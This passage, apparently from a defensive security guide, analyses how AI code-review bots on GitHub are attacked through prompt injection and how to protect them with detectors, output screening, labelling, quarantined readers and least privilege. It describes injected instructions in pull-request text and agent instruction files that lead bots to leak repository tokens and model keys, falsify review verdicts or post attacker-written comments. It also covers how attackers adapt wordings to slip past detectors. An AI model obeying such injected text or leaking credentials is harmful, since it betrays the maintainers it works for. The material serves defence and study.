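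Attacks are probably rare among pull requests, so a detector's reported results make it look better than it is in use. Suppose a project receives 2,000 pull requests, 10 of them malicious. Its detector catches 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 2% of the legitimate ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Honest | about 40 | about 1,950 | 1,990 |

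The detector is right about 98% of the time, but roughly four out of five of its warnings are false. A detector that never flagged anything would be right 99.5% of the time, so overall accuracy is a poor way to compare products. At five minutes per flagged pull request, a maintainer would need about four hours to review the 49 warnings. That may be acceptable for catching nine attacks. If only one of the 2,000 pull requests is malicious, the maintainer does nearly the same work to catch at most one attack.

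False alarms will probably affect some contributors more than others. In a project that builds AI products, the detector may repeatedly flag pull requests from the people who write the prompts. After enough false warnings, a maintainer may start letting flagged pull requests through without checking them, and the detector would then no longer protect the project.

The one missed attack also understates the risk, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 10% chance of passing the detector, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is about 65% (1 − 0.9^10). After 22 attempts, it is about 90%. An attempt that passes the detector still has to persuade the reviewing model, so these figures are not the chance of actual harm.

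The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, and real ones usually are not. If the attacker sends the same text ten times to a deterministic classifier, the last nine attempts add nothing. A maintainer might also block the account after the first warning, which lowers the attacker's chance further. But an attacker who rewrites the text after each refusal is more likely to succeed than calculated. Many review bots make this easy, because the workflow file in a public repository can show which detector the project uses, and the attacker can see whether a review appears. If the detector is freely available, the attacker can test wordings on their own copy and open a pull request only when one passes.

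*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three injection detectors and 71% of the time against a fourth. The hypothetical detector's 10% miss rate is therefore far too low an estimate for a determined attacker. It may be more accurate for someone who copies a known attack unchanged. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for blocking such unsophisticated attempts.

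None of these results comes from pull requests, and no published study appears to have tested an injection detector on them. GitInject measured five defences, separately and in combination, but none was a content detector. Error rates from other kinds of text may not carry over to code and its documentation. A maintainer can estimate the false-alarm rate fairly easily by running a detector over the project's past pull requests, nearly all of which will be honest. Estimating the miss rate is harder because it requires realistic attacks and someone who keeps trying to improve them.

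### Screening the output instead

GitHub Agentic Workflows screens the agent's output as well as its input. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) lists "stage and vet all writes" among the framework's four security principles. The agent's job has read-only permissions and can only propose comments or code changes. If a detection job finds nothing wrong with the proposals, separate jobs with write permission carry them out.

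GitHub's *Threat Detection* page describes the middle step, a job that is on by default whenever a workflow uses these staged writes. The job gives an AI model the proposed comments and code changes, along with the workflow's source, so that the model can compare what the agent did with what the maintainer asked for. The model gives a separate yes or no for signs of prompt injection, a leaked secret and a malicious code change. A single yes blocks every write. A failure of the detection job itself, such as a network error, also blocks them, so the project may lose a review but an unchecked one does not get through.

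By default, the detection job uses the same AI engine as the agent, so text that misled the agent may also mislead the detector, particularly if the agent repeats some of it in its answer. A maintainer can choose a different engine or add ordinary programs such as a secret scanner, which recognises keys by their format and does not follow instructions in the text. Very large code changes can make the job time out. GitHub suggests shortening the content before analysis, among other remedies, but this leaves the removed part unscreened.

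GitHub's documentation gives no detection or false-alarm rates for the job, and there is at least one reported failure. According to Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection*, Noma Security disclosed a demonstration called GitLost in July 2026, in which text in a public issue steered an Agentic Workflow that could read private repositories and post public comments. Daniel Vaughan (2026) writes that the attack also got past the output scan.

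An output screen has little to detect when an attacker manipulates the bot's verdict, because the bot's comment contains no secret or malicious code. A screen that checks only proposed comments and code changes also misses credentials exposed in run logs. Wiz found that when a maintainer turns on detailed logging, the log can expose a credential the agent has read, even if the model recognises it as sensitive and leaves it out of its answer. On a public repository, other people can read that log.

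## Content isolation: keeping contributors' text from acting as instructions

A pull request that passes pre-screening still exposes the model to a stranger's text. Content isolation aims to let the model examine that text without following instructions in it. A project has four options, from weakest to strongest: label the text as untrusted, choose a model whose vendor trained it to give such text less authority, withhold parts of the text, or quarantine it with a model that can return only a few fixed values. Labels and training are weaker because they rely on the model, which can still follow injected instructions. Ordinary software enforces withholding and quarantine, and injected text cannot override it.

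### Labelling untrusted text

The simplest label is a sentence in the prompt. In a freeCodeCamp tutorial on building a review bot, the program tells Claude to treat the diff as untrusted and never to follow instructions inside it. The tutorial calls this a big security improvement, but controlled tests give less reason for confidence.

In 2024 Hines and colleagues at Microsoft tested several ways of marking untrusted text, which they called spotlighting. The simplest, delimiting, puts markers before and after the text. Datamarking inserts a special character between the words so the model can recognise the text's origin at every point. Encoding converts the whole text into a form that a capable model can decode but is less likely to mistake for its owner's instructions. In experiments on OpenAI's GPT models, spotlighting cut the attack success rate from more than 50% to below 2%, with little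 effect on how well the models did their ordinary tasks. Delimiting was the weakest method, partly because an attacker who learns the markers can imitate them.

Those results came from fixed attacks on models that OpenAI has since replaced. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to the defence, as they did with the injection detectors, they beat spotlighting more than 90% of the time. *IssueTrojanBench* (Vaughan, 2026) tests coding agents by planting attacks in issues, and reports a 79% success rate. Spotlighting did not prevent execution in any configuration tested. Moving the text within the issue, translating it into French or changing its capitalisation made no difference, so an attacker does not need to craft the wording. Vaughan notes that a model may acknowledge the boundary around untrusted text and still comply with the text.

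The stronger labels are also awkward to use in code review. Extra characters between words can obscure a program's spacing, which matters in languages such as Python. Encoding a diff makes it longer, and the model must decode each line before judging it. The workflow can label only the text it pastes into the prompt, so if an agent opens files with its own tools, the agent software would have to label every tool result as well.

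A plain delimiter and a warning add almost nothing to the cost of a run, so a maintainer may as well include them. But they are too unreliable to justify giving the bot a credential or tool it would not otherwise have.

### Training models to rank instructions by source

A label works better if the model has learned what the label means. In 2024 Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models on an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank anything that arrives through a tool, such as a web page or a file. Some training examples include low-ranked text that conflicts with the task, and the model learns to answer as if it had never seen that text. Others include low-ranked requests that fit the task, so that the model does not learn to ignore all low-ranked text. A review bot can receive both kinds of request from contributors,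 such as a reasonable one to look closely at the error handling and an unreasonable one to skip the security code.

StruQ (Chen et al., 2025) uses reserved markers to separate the task from untrusted data, and filters those markers out of incoming text so that an outsider cannot forge them. It also trains the model to ignore any instruction in the data section. The model may still fail on wording unlike its training examples, because the separation is learned rather than enforced in code as it is in a parameterised database query.

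Maintainers who use a commercial model cannot add this training themselves. They can only choose a model that resists injection well, and the vendor may change the model's behaviour in the next release. Training appears to help, since most models in the GitInject tests refused every attempt to steal credentials or manipulate the verdict through ordinary text. But those tests used only a few attacks per model, far fewer than a determined attacker might try.

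A large public competition gives a better idea of what persistent attackers can do. *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports that 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios, with agents that called tools, wrote code or operated a computer. Participants planted instructions in material that an agent would read while working for someone else. An attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it.

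The participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (roughly 3%) succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more robust, and some attack strategies worked across 21 of the scenarios and on several vendors' models.

As with injection detectors, repeated attempts raise the risk. At 0.5% per attempt, 100 independent attempts would give an attacker about a 39% chance of at least one success. A project would probably notice 100 hostile pull requests, but the attacker can practise on a private copy of the workflow. These rates may also be lower than those for a simple theft, because the rule requires the agent to hide the attack, whereas a thief only needs the key to appear briefly in a comment.

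Vendors have released newer models since the competition, so its exact rates may not apply to a bot installed today. Its evidence against relying on the model alone is stronger, because all 13 models failed under the same rules. Isbarov and colleagues cite the competition when they conclude that models cannot yet reliably identify a malicious instruction by its content.

Training also doesn't prevent attacks through the instruction file, as the GitInject results showed. Better training could make the problem worse, since it teaches the model to obey whatever arrives with the owner's authority. The defence has to be applied before the model sees the file.

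### Removing text that people cannot see

GitHub does not display everything in a pull request's description, so a maintainer can approve a description that looks harmless while the model receives additional text. The Claude Code Action removes several kinds of hidden markup before it builds the prompt. Anthropic warns that new ways around this may emerge and recommends that maintainers read the raw text of outside contributions before Claude processes them, which means the review is no longer fully automatic.

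GitHub Agentic Workflows cleans titles, descriptions and comments in a separate step before the agent starts. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the step turns markup tags into plain text, strips control characters and normalises unusual characters. It also replaces links to domains outside the workflow's trusted list, which makes it harder to send information out through them. It turns mentions of other users into plain text so that the agent does not notify them by accident.

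This kind of cleaning brings what the model reads closer to what a person reads. It doesn't remove visible instructions, because an ordinary English sentence contains no suspicious markup. It also suits descriptions better than code, because a web page under review may contain hidden elements for good reasons, and a bot that doesn't receive them could miss a flaw. GitHub's step covers only text from the event, so an instruction planted in a source file reaches the agent unchanged.

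A maintainer can also leave out text based on who wrote it. The Claude Code Action has one setting that passes on comments only from listed accounts and another that excludes listed accounts. If an account is on both lists, the exclusion applies. Filtering this way can stop a stranger from reaching the bot by commenting on an insider's pull request, but it also hides useful discussion from the bot. Some projects may want to withhold the pull request's description as well, mainly to protect the bot's judgement, so that measure belongs with the defences against verdict manipulation.

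### Loading instruction files from the project's own branch

An agent treats a contributor's instruction file as instructions because of where it finds the file. If the workflow takes CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md from the base branch instead of the pull request branch, the agent gets the version that the project has already merged. The contributor's edit still appears in the diff, where the bot can review it like any other text. An honest improvement to the file doesn't affect the bot until someone merges it, but this is a minor drawback.

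Which version of the instruction files the agent loads depends largely on the folder it starts from. For workflows that run with the project's secrets, Anthropic recommends placing the base branch at the root of the working folder. If the agent also needs the contributor's files, the workflow can copy them into a subfolder and give the agent access to it. This is safe only if the agent doesn't load instruction files from that subfolder. That needs checking for each tool, because some vendors' tools apply instruction files found deep in the project to the code around them. OpenAI says its hosted Codex review, for instance, applies the AGENTS.md file closest to each changed file.

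Version 7 of GitHub's checkout component pushes maintainers towards the safer arrangement. According to GitHub, it refuses to fetch a fork's code in workflows triggered by `pull_request_target`, and in workflows that start when another workflow finishes if a pull request triggered the earlier one. Under the ordinary `pull_request` trigger, it still copies the merge commit, including any instruction file the contributor added, so a bot that runs there needs its own safeguard.

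Deleting instruction files from the contributor's copy is a common alternative. Like a rule about changed paths, it depends on a list that becomes outdated as vendors add formats. During their study, Isbarov and colleagues saw the relevant files expand from Markdown to custom commands in TOML, a format for settings, and then to custom tools written in Python and TypeScript. OpenAI names a second file, AGENTS.override.md, and lets a project configure other documents as a fallback. Removing all Markdown avoids some of the work of updating the list but also hides legitimate documentation from the bot, a drawback that the GitInject defence tests measured.

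Replacing only named files with the project's versions requires such a list, even when the vendor maintains it, but starting from the base branch doesn't, since everything at the root then comes from the project.

Neither method helps once a harmful instruction file is on the base branch. Liu and colleagues tested this in 2025 with rule files that developers might adopt from a public collection. As Isbarov and colleagues recount, the planted rules got GitHub Copilot and the code editor Cursor to run malicious commands up to 84% of the time. An attacker can also get an agent with write access to change the instruction file itself. In the benchmark Vaughan describes, attacks that asked the agent to add permissive rules to AGENTS.md succeeded 84.7% of the time. If someone merges that edit, later runs will load it as the owners' guidance. A project should therefore review changes to these files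 as carefully as changes to its workflows.

### What the vendors have changed

Isbarov and colleagues disclosed their findings to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google before publishing the attacks, and caution that any result may have changed since. All three vendors now give some protection or warning, but a maintainer cannot assume that any of their tools ignores a stranger's instruction file in every setup.

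OSV's *CVE-2026-47751* (2026) describes a flaw in versions of Anthropic's Claude Code Action before 1.0.74. The action read a list of external tool servers from a file in the contributor's branch and enabled every server on it, so a stranger could run code on the runner and steal the workflow's secrets. Since version 1.0.74, the action has restored that file and the `.claude` folder from the base branch before the agent starts.

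The advisory does not mention the CLAUDE.md file at the project root, which the GitInject attacks used. Anthropic says more broadly that the protection restores "project configuration" from the base branch, but does not list the files. It also says that the lower-level Claude Code Base Action, which some maintainers use to build their own workflows, does not restore anything. A maintainer can check whether a given version restores the root CLAUDE.md by opening a test pull request that adds a harmless, easily recognised preference to it and seeing whether the review follows that preference.

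In April, Google changed the Gemini CLI so that, from version 0.39.1, a maintainer must declare the working folder trusted before an unattended run loads its settings and environment variables. Earlier versions trusted the folder automatically in unattended runs, a flaw that OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) gives the maximum severity score of 10. The advisory credits researchers at Novee Security and Pillar Security, so the change was probably not a response to GitInject.

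In an untrusted folder, the Gemini CLI ignores the project's settings, custom commands and tool servers, according to Gemini CLI's *Trusted Folders*. In February, the project collaborator galz10 (2026) proposed a warning message that adds GEMINI.md to the list. This behaviour would suit reviews of a stranger's code, but an unattended bot cannot easily use it, because with the trust feature on, the program stops with an error if the folder is untrusted. The maintainer can get it running again by declaring the folder trusted, but it then loads everything it would otherwise ignore.

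Google advises maintainers whose workflows handle untrusted input to harden those workflows and then set the same trust variable. The change therefore forces maintainers to decide, but gives them no mode in which the bot reads the code and ignores its instruction files. The documentation also describes the trust feature as off by default, which seems to conflict with the advisory. A test pull request is worthwhile here too.

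OpenAI relies more on warnings. In its guidance for the Codex Action, it tells maintainers to treat AGENTS.md from a pull request as untrusted input, but describes no automatic way to exclude it. The security company PromptArmor quotes OpenAI's documentation as saying that Codex loads project configuration only in projects the user trusts, but notes that users normally have to grant that trust to open a new folder. Waizman (2026), writing for the security vendor Backslash, reported in July that Codex in its non-interactive mode still carried out instructions from AGENTS.md before acting on the user's request.

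Instruction files are gaining influence over reviews. On 20 July OpenAI added custom repository rules in AGENTS.md to its hosted code review, according to AgentPedia (2026). Teams want a reviewer that follows their conventions, and it can learn them only from a source it trusts. As Isbarov and colleagues put it, "Removing the trust removes the feature." The practical aim is to ensure that the reviewer trusts only a copy of the instruction file that the project has already accepted.

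### Quarantining the reader

Even with safe instruction files, the model has to read the contributor's code, and that text may take control of the model. Quarantine limits what the model can pass on if this happens. A model with no tools or credentials reads the submission and returns values in a fixed format. A separate program checks the values and acts on them.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., June 2025) recommends that once an agent has read untrusted text, its designers should make it impossible for that text to trigger any consequential action. The paper describes six ways to do this, two of which fit code review well. In the dual-model pattern, a privileged model plans and uses tools while a quarantined one handles the untrusted text. In the map-reduce pattern, separate model calls each read one item and return a restricted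 result, and a further step combines the results. A review bot could read each changed file in its own call, so that an instruction in the documentation could not affect the findings on the security code. However, it would then miss flaws that only appear when someone reads two files together.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also consider a coding agent that relies on code and documentation from outsiders. In their safest version, a quarantined model reduces that material to a formal description of the available functions, with strict limits, such as on name length. The agent loses the examples and explanations, but an injected instruction could reach it only if the conversion preserved it.

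CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) extends the dual-model pattern to general-purpose agents. Suppose a maintainer asks an assistant to find the component named in a bug report and apply the matching label. A planning model receives only the maintainer's request and writes a short program for the task. A quarantined model reads the report and extracts the component's name. An interpreter runs the program and records that the name came from an outsider. Before each tool call, it checks a policy on what the program may do with values from that source. The report can influence which label the assistant chooses, but it cannot add a step to the program.

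On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. That loss is modest for a defence that does not depend on recognising attacks. But AgentDojo consists of 97 tasks in four simulated applications, and the results do not measure how well CaMeL reviews code. The guarantee also covers only the actions a system takes and the places its data can go. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that it does not stop an attack that only makes a summary false, which matters here because a review is largely a summary of what the model found.

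A review bot can usually be simpler than CaMeL. Its task is the same on every run, so a maintainer can write the controlling program once instead of using a planning model. CaMeL's tracking becomes more useful if people can give the bot open-ended requests.

### A reviewer with four fields

A reviewer could return a list of findings, each with a file, a line, a flaw category and a severity. The model identifies each file by its number in the program's own list of changed files, and the line must fall within the change. It chooses the category from ten options, such as "missing permission check", and the severity from four. It may return at most 20 findings. The model sees the diff but has no tools and no access to secrets.

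The program rejects any answer that does not fit. For each valid finding, it posts the maintainers' prewritten sentence for that category on the line. The contributor's text never becomes part of the comment, and the model cannot choose any other action. This affects the four harms as follows.

| Harm | Does the design stop it? | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Credential theft | Yes, if no secret reaches the model | A secret committed in the diff is already public |
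| Unauthorised actions | Yes, beyond posting or withholding a finding | A later step may act on the findings without a check |
| Verdict manipulation | No | The model can return an empty list or a wrong severity |
| Running up the bill | Partly | The owner still pays for the model to read each submission |

The fixed fields would slow the leak of a credential that the model could see, but they would not prevent it. With 200 changed lines, ten categories and four severities, each finding has 8,000 possible values. An ordered list of ten findings has more possible combinations than a 128-bit key, so it could in principle encode such a key. The program must therefore keep its posting token and the model key in a process that the model cannot inspect.

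The prices that Isbarov and colleagues give for Claude Opus 4.7 allow an estimate of the saving. Reading a pull-request description of the maximum length once costs about $0.11. Their attack produced a very long answer that cost $0.80, and the agent repeatedly resubmitted the conversation, which brought the total to $1.11. A quarantined reader makes a single call. If it could return no more than 500 tokens (the word fragments by which vendors charge), the same description would cost about $0.12, plus the price of reading the diff, though an attacker could still repeat the submission.

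Verdict manipulation gets past the program's checks because a false answer can be in a valid format. For the web-security module with the subtle flaw in the GitInject tests, an uncompromised reader would return one finding with the right file, line and category. A reader under the attacker's control would return an empty list, which is also the correct output for a sound module. The program can reject a line number that does not exist, but it cannot independently determine which flaws should be on the list. A stricter format would not help, because it would still have to allow "no flaw" as an answer.

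The program can at least avoid overstating that answer by reporting only that the model listed no findings in ten named categories, which is a narrower claim than approval. It should also treat a malformed answer or a failed call as a missing review. The freeCodeCamp bot similarly reports a failure whenever Claude's answer does not match the required format.

That bot resembles a quarantined reader, since its model has no tools and returns structured data, including a file, a line and a severity. A small difference in the format weakens the isolation, because each finding also has a free-text title, summary, evidence and recommendation, which the program posts to the pull request. The validation checks only that these fields contain text, so an attacker who controls the model can publish a convincing false explanation under the bot's name. The format also includes an overall verdict of "pass",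 "warn" or "fail", which gives the attacker a clear target.

The tutorial's bot also sends only the first 4,000 characters of the diff to the model, to limit cost. Any flaw after that point goes unreviewed even without prompt injection, yet the posted verdict appears to cover the whole change. A quarantined reader with a size limit should report which files it did not read.

Removing free text makes the review less useful. A maintainer who sees "line 48, missing permission check, high" has to work out which user could do what and whether the model has misunderstood the code, so false alarms take longer to dismiss. Contributors also lose suggested fixes, and newcomers lose explanations they might have learned from.

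The fixed categories also restrict what the bot can report. Three of the five legitimate tasks in the GitInject defence tests fit the four fields reasonably well, provided that the list has a category for each: finding a vulnerability, noticing missing tests and spotting outdated documentation. The fourth checks that the bot does not raise a false alarm over something that resembles a secret, and the bot can answer correctly by returning an empty list. The fifth is to judge whether a change fixes a known vulnerability, which needs a field for yes, no or uncertain. An unusual design mistake would fit none of the ten categories. Adding an "other" category would show a person which line to check but not what to look for.

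A project can restore the explanation for human readers without passing it to other software. The program could store the model's text separately, mark it as unverified, and show it only when a maintainer opens a finding. The text could still mislead the maintainer, but it could not trigger an action by itself. This separation fails if another agent reads the explanation, such as a coding assistant that fixes whatever the reviewer reports. The contributor's instruction could then reach an agent with write access, inside a comment that appears to come from the project's own bot. Sending the assistant only the four fields prevents this, but the assistant will still read the contributor's text when it opens the file to make the fix.

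## Least privilege: limiting what the bot can reach and change

The reviewer with four fields has no tools or credentials, but most review bots are agents with both. Least privilege removes all access and abilities that the review does not need, so an injected instruction can do little even when the model follows it. For example, an injected instruction cannot make the bot reveal a key if the bot has no access to that key.

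Microsoft recommends the Agents Rule of Two, which resembles the lethal trifecta. Under this rule, a workflow should never combine all three of untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate with the outside. Since a review bot has to read strangers' text and post its review, it must not have access to secrets and private data. That access comes from several sources, and a maintainer has to block each one.

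### The powers one at a time

The repository token determines what a hijacked bot can change on GitHub. An attacker may be able to push code if the token can write to the repository's contents, and can relabel or close issues if it can write to issues. A review bot only needs to read the code and comment on the pull request, but any GitHub token that can comment on a pull request can also change its title or close it. A project that wants a tighter limit has to keep the write token away from the agent and have a separate job post the review.

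A stolen built-in token stops working when the job ends. A personal access token, which a user creates and stores as a secret, can last for months and may cover every repository the user can reach. GitHub Agentic Workflows used to require a personal access token, but since 11 June they can use the built-in token instead, according to GitHub's *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026). Projects that set up their workflows earlier should switch and then revoke the old token.

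The checkout step can put the repository token within the agent's reach even if the workflow never passes it to the agent. By default, the step saves the token on the runner's disk so that later Git commands can log in, and a tool that reads files may find it there. In the GitInject tests, an attack through a pull-request description used this copy to steal the token. The one-line setting `persist-credentials: false` stops the step from saving the token. A review bot that never pushes code loses nothing by using it. Isbarov and colleagues recommend the setting for every repository that uses the checkout component, with or without an AI agent. However, the Gemini workflow they tested already had it, and an attack through GEMINI.md still recovered a repository token from another folder on the runner.

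The model key is harder to remove because the agent cannot work without it. A thief can use the key from any machine and for any purpose, at the owner's expense. The Gemini CLI withholds the key from the commands it starts, but an instruction-file attack recovered it from the CLI's process. Keeping the key in a proxy, a separate program that adds the key to the agent's requests and forwards them to the vendor, is safer. Maintainers who cannot run a proxy can at least limit the loss. Microsoft advises them to use a different key for each workflow and environment, and to watch for new IP addresses, sudden increases in traffic and calls to services the workflow has never used.

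Shell and file tools let a bot act on injected instructions. With an unrestricted shell, the attacker can do almost anything the job can do, including stealing credentials and making unauthorised changes. Most agents let a maintainer list the permitted tools or commands, but a list that looks harmless may still allow too much. The Gemini workflow allowed only five shell commands, which read, search or print text, and these were enough to steal credentials. Tools that write files need the same care, because a later step may run what the agent has written. Isbarov and colleagues warn that blocking shell commands does not prevent this.

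Network access lets a hijacked agent send data to an attacker's server or download a program. A firewall that allows connections only to named domains prevents the simplest forms of both. The list of allowed domains needs to be short, since any allowed site that accepts uploads can receive stolen data.

If the bot can access other repositories, text in a public project can affect private ones. The built-in token covers only the repository where the workflow runs, so wider access usually comes from a personal access token or a GitHub App installed across the whole organisation. The maintainer can restrict either to the repository under review.

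Jobs can also affect one another through shared storage, as the Cline incident showed, so a review bot should have its own cache or no cache at all.

### What the vendors' workflows allow

Isbarov and colleagues recorded the settings of the workflows they tested in a paper that covers material up to September 2026. Vendors may have changed their examples since then.

| Workflow | Trigger tested | Does checkout leave the token on disk? | Agent's tools |
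|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, pull-request review | `pull_request` | Yes (version 6) | Viewing and commenting on pull requests |
| Claude, issue triage | Issue event | Yes (version 6) | Unrestricted |
| Codex, pull-request review | `pull_request` | Yes (version 5) | Codex's default sandbox |
| Gemini assistant | `pull_request_target` (published with `pull_request`) | No | Five shell commands for text |
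| Cline assistant | Comment | Yes (version 4) | Unrestricted |

The two Claude workflows use the same component with opposite settings. The triage example also lets any GitHub user start the bot, so copying it is far riskier than copying the review example. The two attacks on the triage workflow failed with every Claude model tried, apparently because the models refused them, but refusal is weak protection for an agent with unrestricted tools.

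The review example is narrower, but two Claude models still leaked the repository token when the attack came through CLAUDE.md. Its tool list also matters because the Claude Code Action normally works through an app that can write to the project's code, and the list has to prevent a review agent from using that access.

The Codex sandbox blocks outside connections and hides the repository token from the environment of the commands it runs, but it lets the agent read files, including the one where the checkout step saved the token. Adding `persist-credentials: false` to the Codex workflow would remove this copy. The Gemini workflow has the setting, but the trigger used in the test supplies secrets to pull requests from forks. Google documents this trigger with a security warning.

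None of the three checkout versions in the table includes the refusal that GitHub added in version 7. Before using a copied example, a maintainer should update the checkout component, turn off the saved token and shorten the tool list.

### GitHub's read-only agent and staged writes

GitHub Agentic Workflows is the fullest published example of least privilege for agents in workflows. GitHub described its architecture in March. The tool became generally available on GitHub's Free, Team and Enterprise plans on 28 October (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*).

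In an ordinary workflow, all the programs in a job share a runner and can often read the same credentials. GitHub assumes in its threat model that an agent in this position will try to read and change things it should not, and will misuse any channels it has. The framework therefore separates the agent from the credentials and from the jobs that make changes.

The first restrictions apply when the maintainer compiles the workflow, before anything runs. According to GitHub, strict mode rejects write permissions for the agent and requires an explicit list of network domains without wildcards. The compiler also pins each outside component to an exact version, so that later changes to it do not enter the workflow unnoticed.

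The agent runs in a container, an isolated environment on the runner that does not hold the model key or the GitHub credential. It can reach the outside only through three trusted programs, each in its own container. A firewall passes web traffic only to domains on the maintainer's list. A model proxy adds the key to the agent's requests. A tool gateway holds the credentials for GitHub and other services, and offers only the tools that the maintainer has allowed. A review bot might have tools for searching the code and listing commits, but none for deleting a repository.

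GitHub warns that the proxy is not a barrier against other code already running in the agent's container. Such code may be able to send its own requests through the proxy, so an attacker who cannot steal the key could still use it to spend the owner's money until the run ends.

The agent cannot post its review directly either. It calls a tool that records a proposed comment, label or pull request in a structured file. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft from May, requires this file to pass through GitHub's storage for workflow results, which leaves a record. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting models to tools.) The specification also forbids the agent and the privileged job from sharing memory or credentials.

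Once the proposals pass GitHub's threat-detection job, a write job checks them against the maintainer's limits on the types of write and the number of each, and rejects any that break those limits. Each write job should have only the permissions its own type of write requires. For instance, a job that creates issues has no permission to change pull requests.

Suppose a maintainer allows a review bot to post one comment, and an attacker injects an instruction to post 20 and open a pull request containing a backdoor. The agent has no tool for opening a pull request, and the write job will post at most one comment. That job can also remove links to unapproved sites and text that looks like a known type of key. But the attacker can still influence the rest of the comment. GitHub's specification lists such "legitimate-seeming but contextually inappropriate content" as a remaining risk. It also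 rates pattern-based detection of secrets as only moderately effective, because unfamiliar formats get through.

The specification also separates the notes that an agent saves for later runs. GitHub keeps these notes in different branches according to the trust level of the run that wrote them. Otherwise, a run that had read a stranger's text could leave instructions for a more trusted run to follow.

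The firewall, proxy and gateway each keep logs, which help a maintainer work out what happened in an attack. The logs do not limit what the agent can do, but GitHub notes that it could later add controls wherever it can observe traffic.

All of this depends on how the maintainer configures the workflow. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) reports that the protections do not cover direct write permissions or custom jobs. If a maintainer adds a custom job that holds a publishing key and acts on the agent's answer, that job needs its own checks.

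### Checking staged output before a script uses it

An attacker may have influenced the text that a privileged job receives in a staged write. Most of the flaws Wang and colleagues found involved privileged jobs handling such text. Moving the write permission to another job does not help if that job carries out every instruction in the model's answer.

The most direct danger is script injection through the model's answer. If a triage bot returns a label name and the write job pastes it into a shell script, an attacker who controls the answer may be able to run commands with the job's write permission. The job should instead pass the label as a value that no shell interprets, as it should with a pull request's title.

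That fixes the script, but the label itself may still trigger something harmful. In a project that uses GitHub's integrity filter, one label may raise an item to "approved". If the bot can apply that label, a stranger can write text that leads the bot to give that same text a higher trust level. Other labels may start a deployment or a merge. The job should accept only labels from a fixed list that excludes any label another workflow treats as a maintainer's decision.

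The job should also determine where to write, without relying on the model. If it takes the pull request's number from the model's answer, an attacker may be able to redirect the comment to another discussion. The job can get the correct number from GitHub's event data instead. For proposed code changes, it can check every file path and refuse edits to workflows and instruction files.

Free text is the hardest part to check. A program can limit the text's length, remove links and block notifications to other users, but cannot determine whether a claim about the code is true. A write job should therefore never run a command or script that the agent has supplied, even if the explanation beside it seems reasonable.

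### Reviews that need to run tests

A bot with no shell cannot build the project or run its tests. In the GitInject defence tests, one of the five legitimate tasks needed a shell and failed without it. A reviewer that suspects a bug can often confirm it by writing and running a small test, but a bot that can only read code has to report the suspicion without that evidence.

GitHub calls this a "fundamental trade-off between security and utility". Builds need compilers, scripts and other software already on the runner, and copying all of it into the agent's container would be slow to set up and maintain. GitHub instead makes the runner's files visible inside the container as read-only and replaces selected folders with empty ones, so the agent can use the installed software without seeing everything on the machine.

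This arrangement leaves some room for mistakes. In one mode described in GitHub's documentation, the agent can write to the runner's home and temporary folders. A setup step that leaves a credential in a visible folder could expose it to the agent, so maintainers should check what earlier steps write to disk. For builds that download packages, GitHub provides ready-made domain lists for languages such as Python, but each added domain gives a hijacked agent another place to connect to.

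Tests are programs, so a malicious test from an outside contributor can read anything the job running it can read, even without prompt injection. Keeping the model key outside the container is therefore even more important for a bot that runs tests than for one that only reads them.

A project can avoid much of the risk by running the tests in an ordinary `pull_request` job and giving the bot the results. This job has no secrets when the change comes from a fork. The review then has to wait for the tests, and the bot cannot test its own ideas. The results are also untrusted text, since a contributor can choose what a failing test prints. Tests that need real credentials, such as those that use a cloud database, cannot run this way. The bot should state that it has not seen their results, and a maintainer can run them after examining the change.

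### A file tool outside the sandbox

Microsoft's June study of the Claude Code GitHub Action shows how a restriction can fail when it covers only one tool. Anthropic had recognised the danger of letting strangers trigger an agent that can run shell commands, so when a workflow admitted users without write access, the action automatically ran those commands in a sandbox and removed secrets from their environment.

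The tool for reading files ran outside that sandbox, in the agent's main process, which held the model key. In Microsoft's laboratory test, text from an untrusted user led the agent to read the key with this tool and disclose it. The agent could have sent the key out through a web request, a GitHub comment or a detailed log, depending on the workflow's settings. GitHub's scanner, which hides credentials with known formats, did not catch the key.

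Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May in Claude Code 2.1.128 by blocking the file tool from opening certain sensitive system files. This closes the route Microsoft found, but it relies on a list of forbidden files. A proxy outside the agent's container keeps the key out of the agent's reach altogether, and Microsoft directs maintainers to GitHub's architecture for that kind of separation.

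The researchers first had an AI model probe the running system without its source code, and an hour of this produced nothing useful. They found the gap after giving the model the code and directing its analysis. Listing every tool and checking what each one can read is therefore more useful to a maintainer than trying a few attacks.

Microsoft also saw injection attempts in public repositories. In one case, a bot could search files, read them and propose changes in a pull request. Text in an issue led it to propose malicious content for a documentation page. If someone had merged the change, the page could have stolen visitors' login sessions. Microsoft believes the attacker was testing the method on a copy of a larger project. The attack needed only the tools the bot had for its normal work, not a shell or a secret from the runner.

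### GitLost and the public comment

Levi's *GitLost*, written for Noma Security and dated 6 July, describes a different test of GitHub's architecture. The workflow started when someone assigned an issue. It read the issue's title and text and could post a comment in reply. It also had read access to other repositories in the organisation, including private ones.

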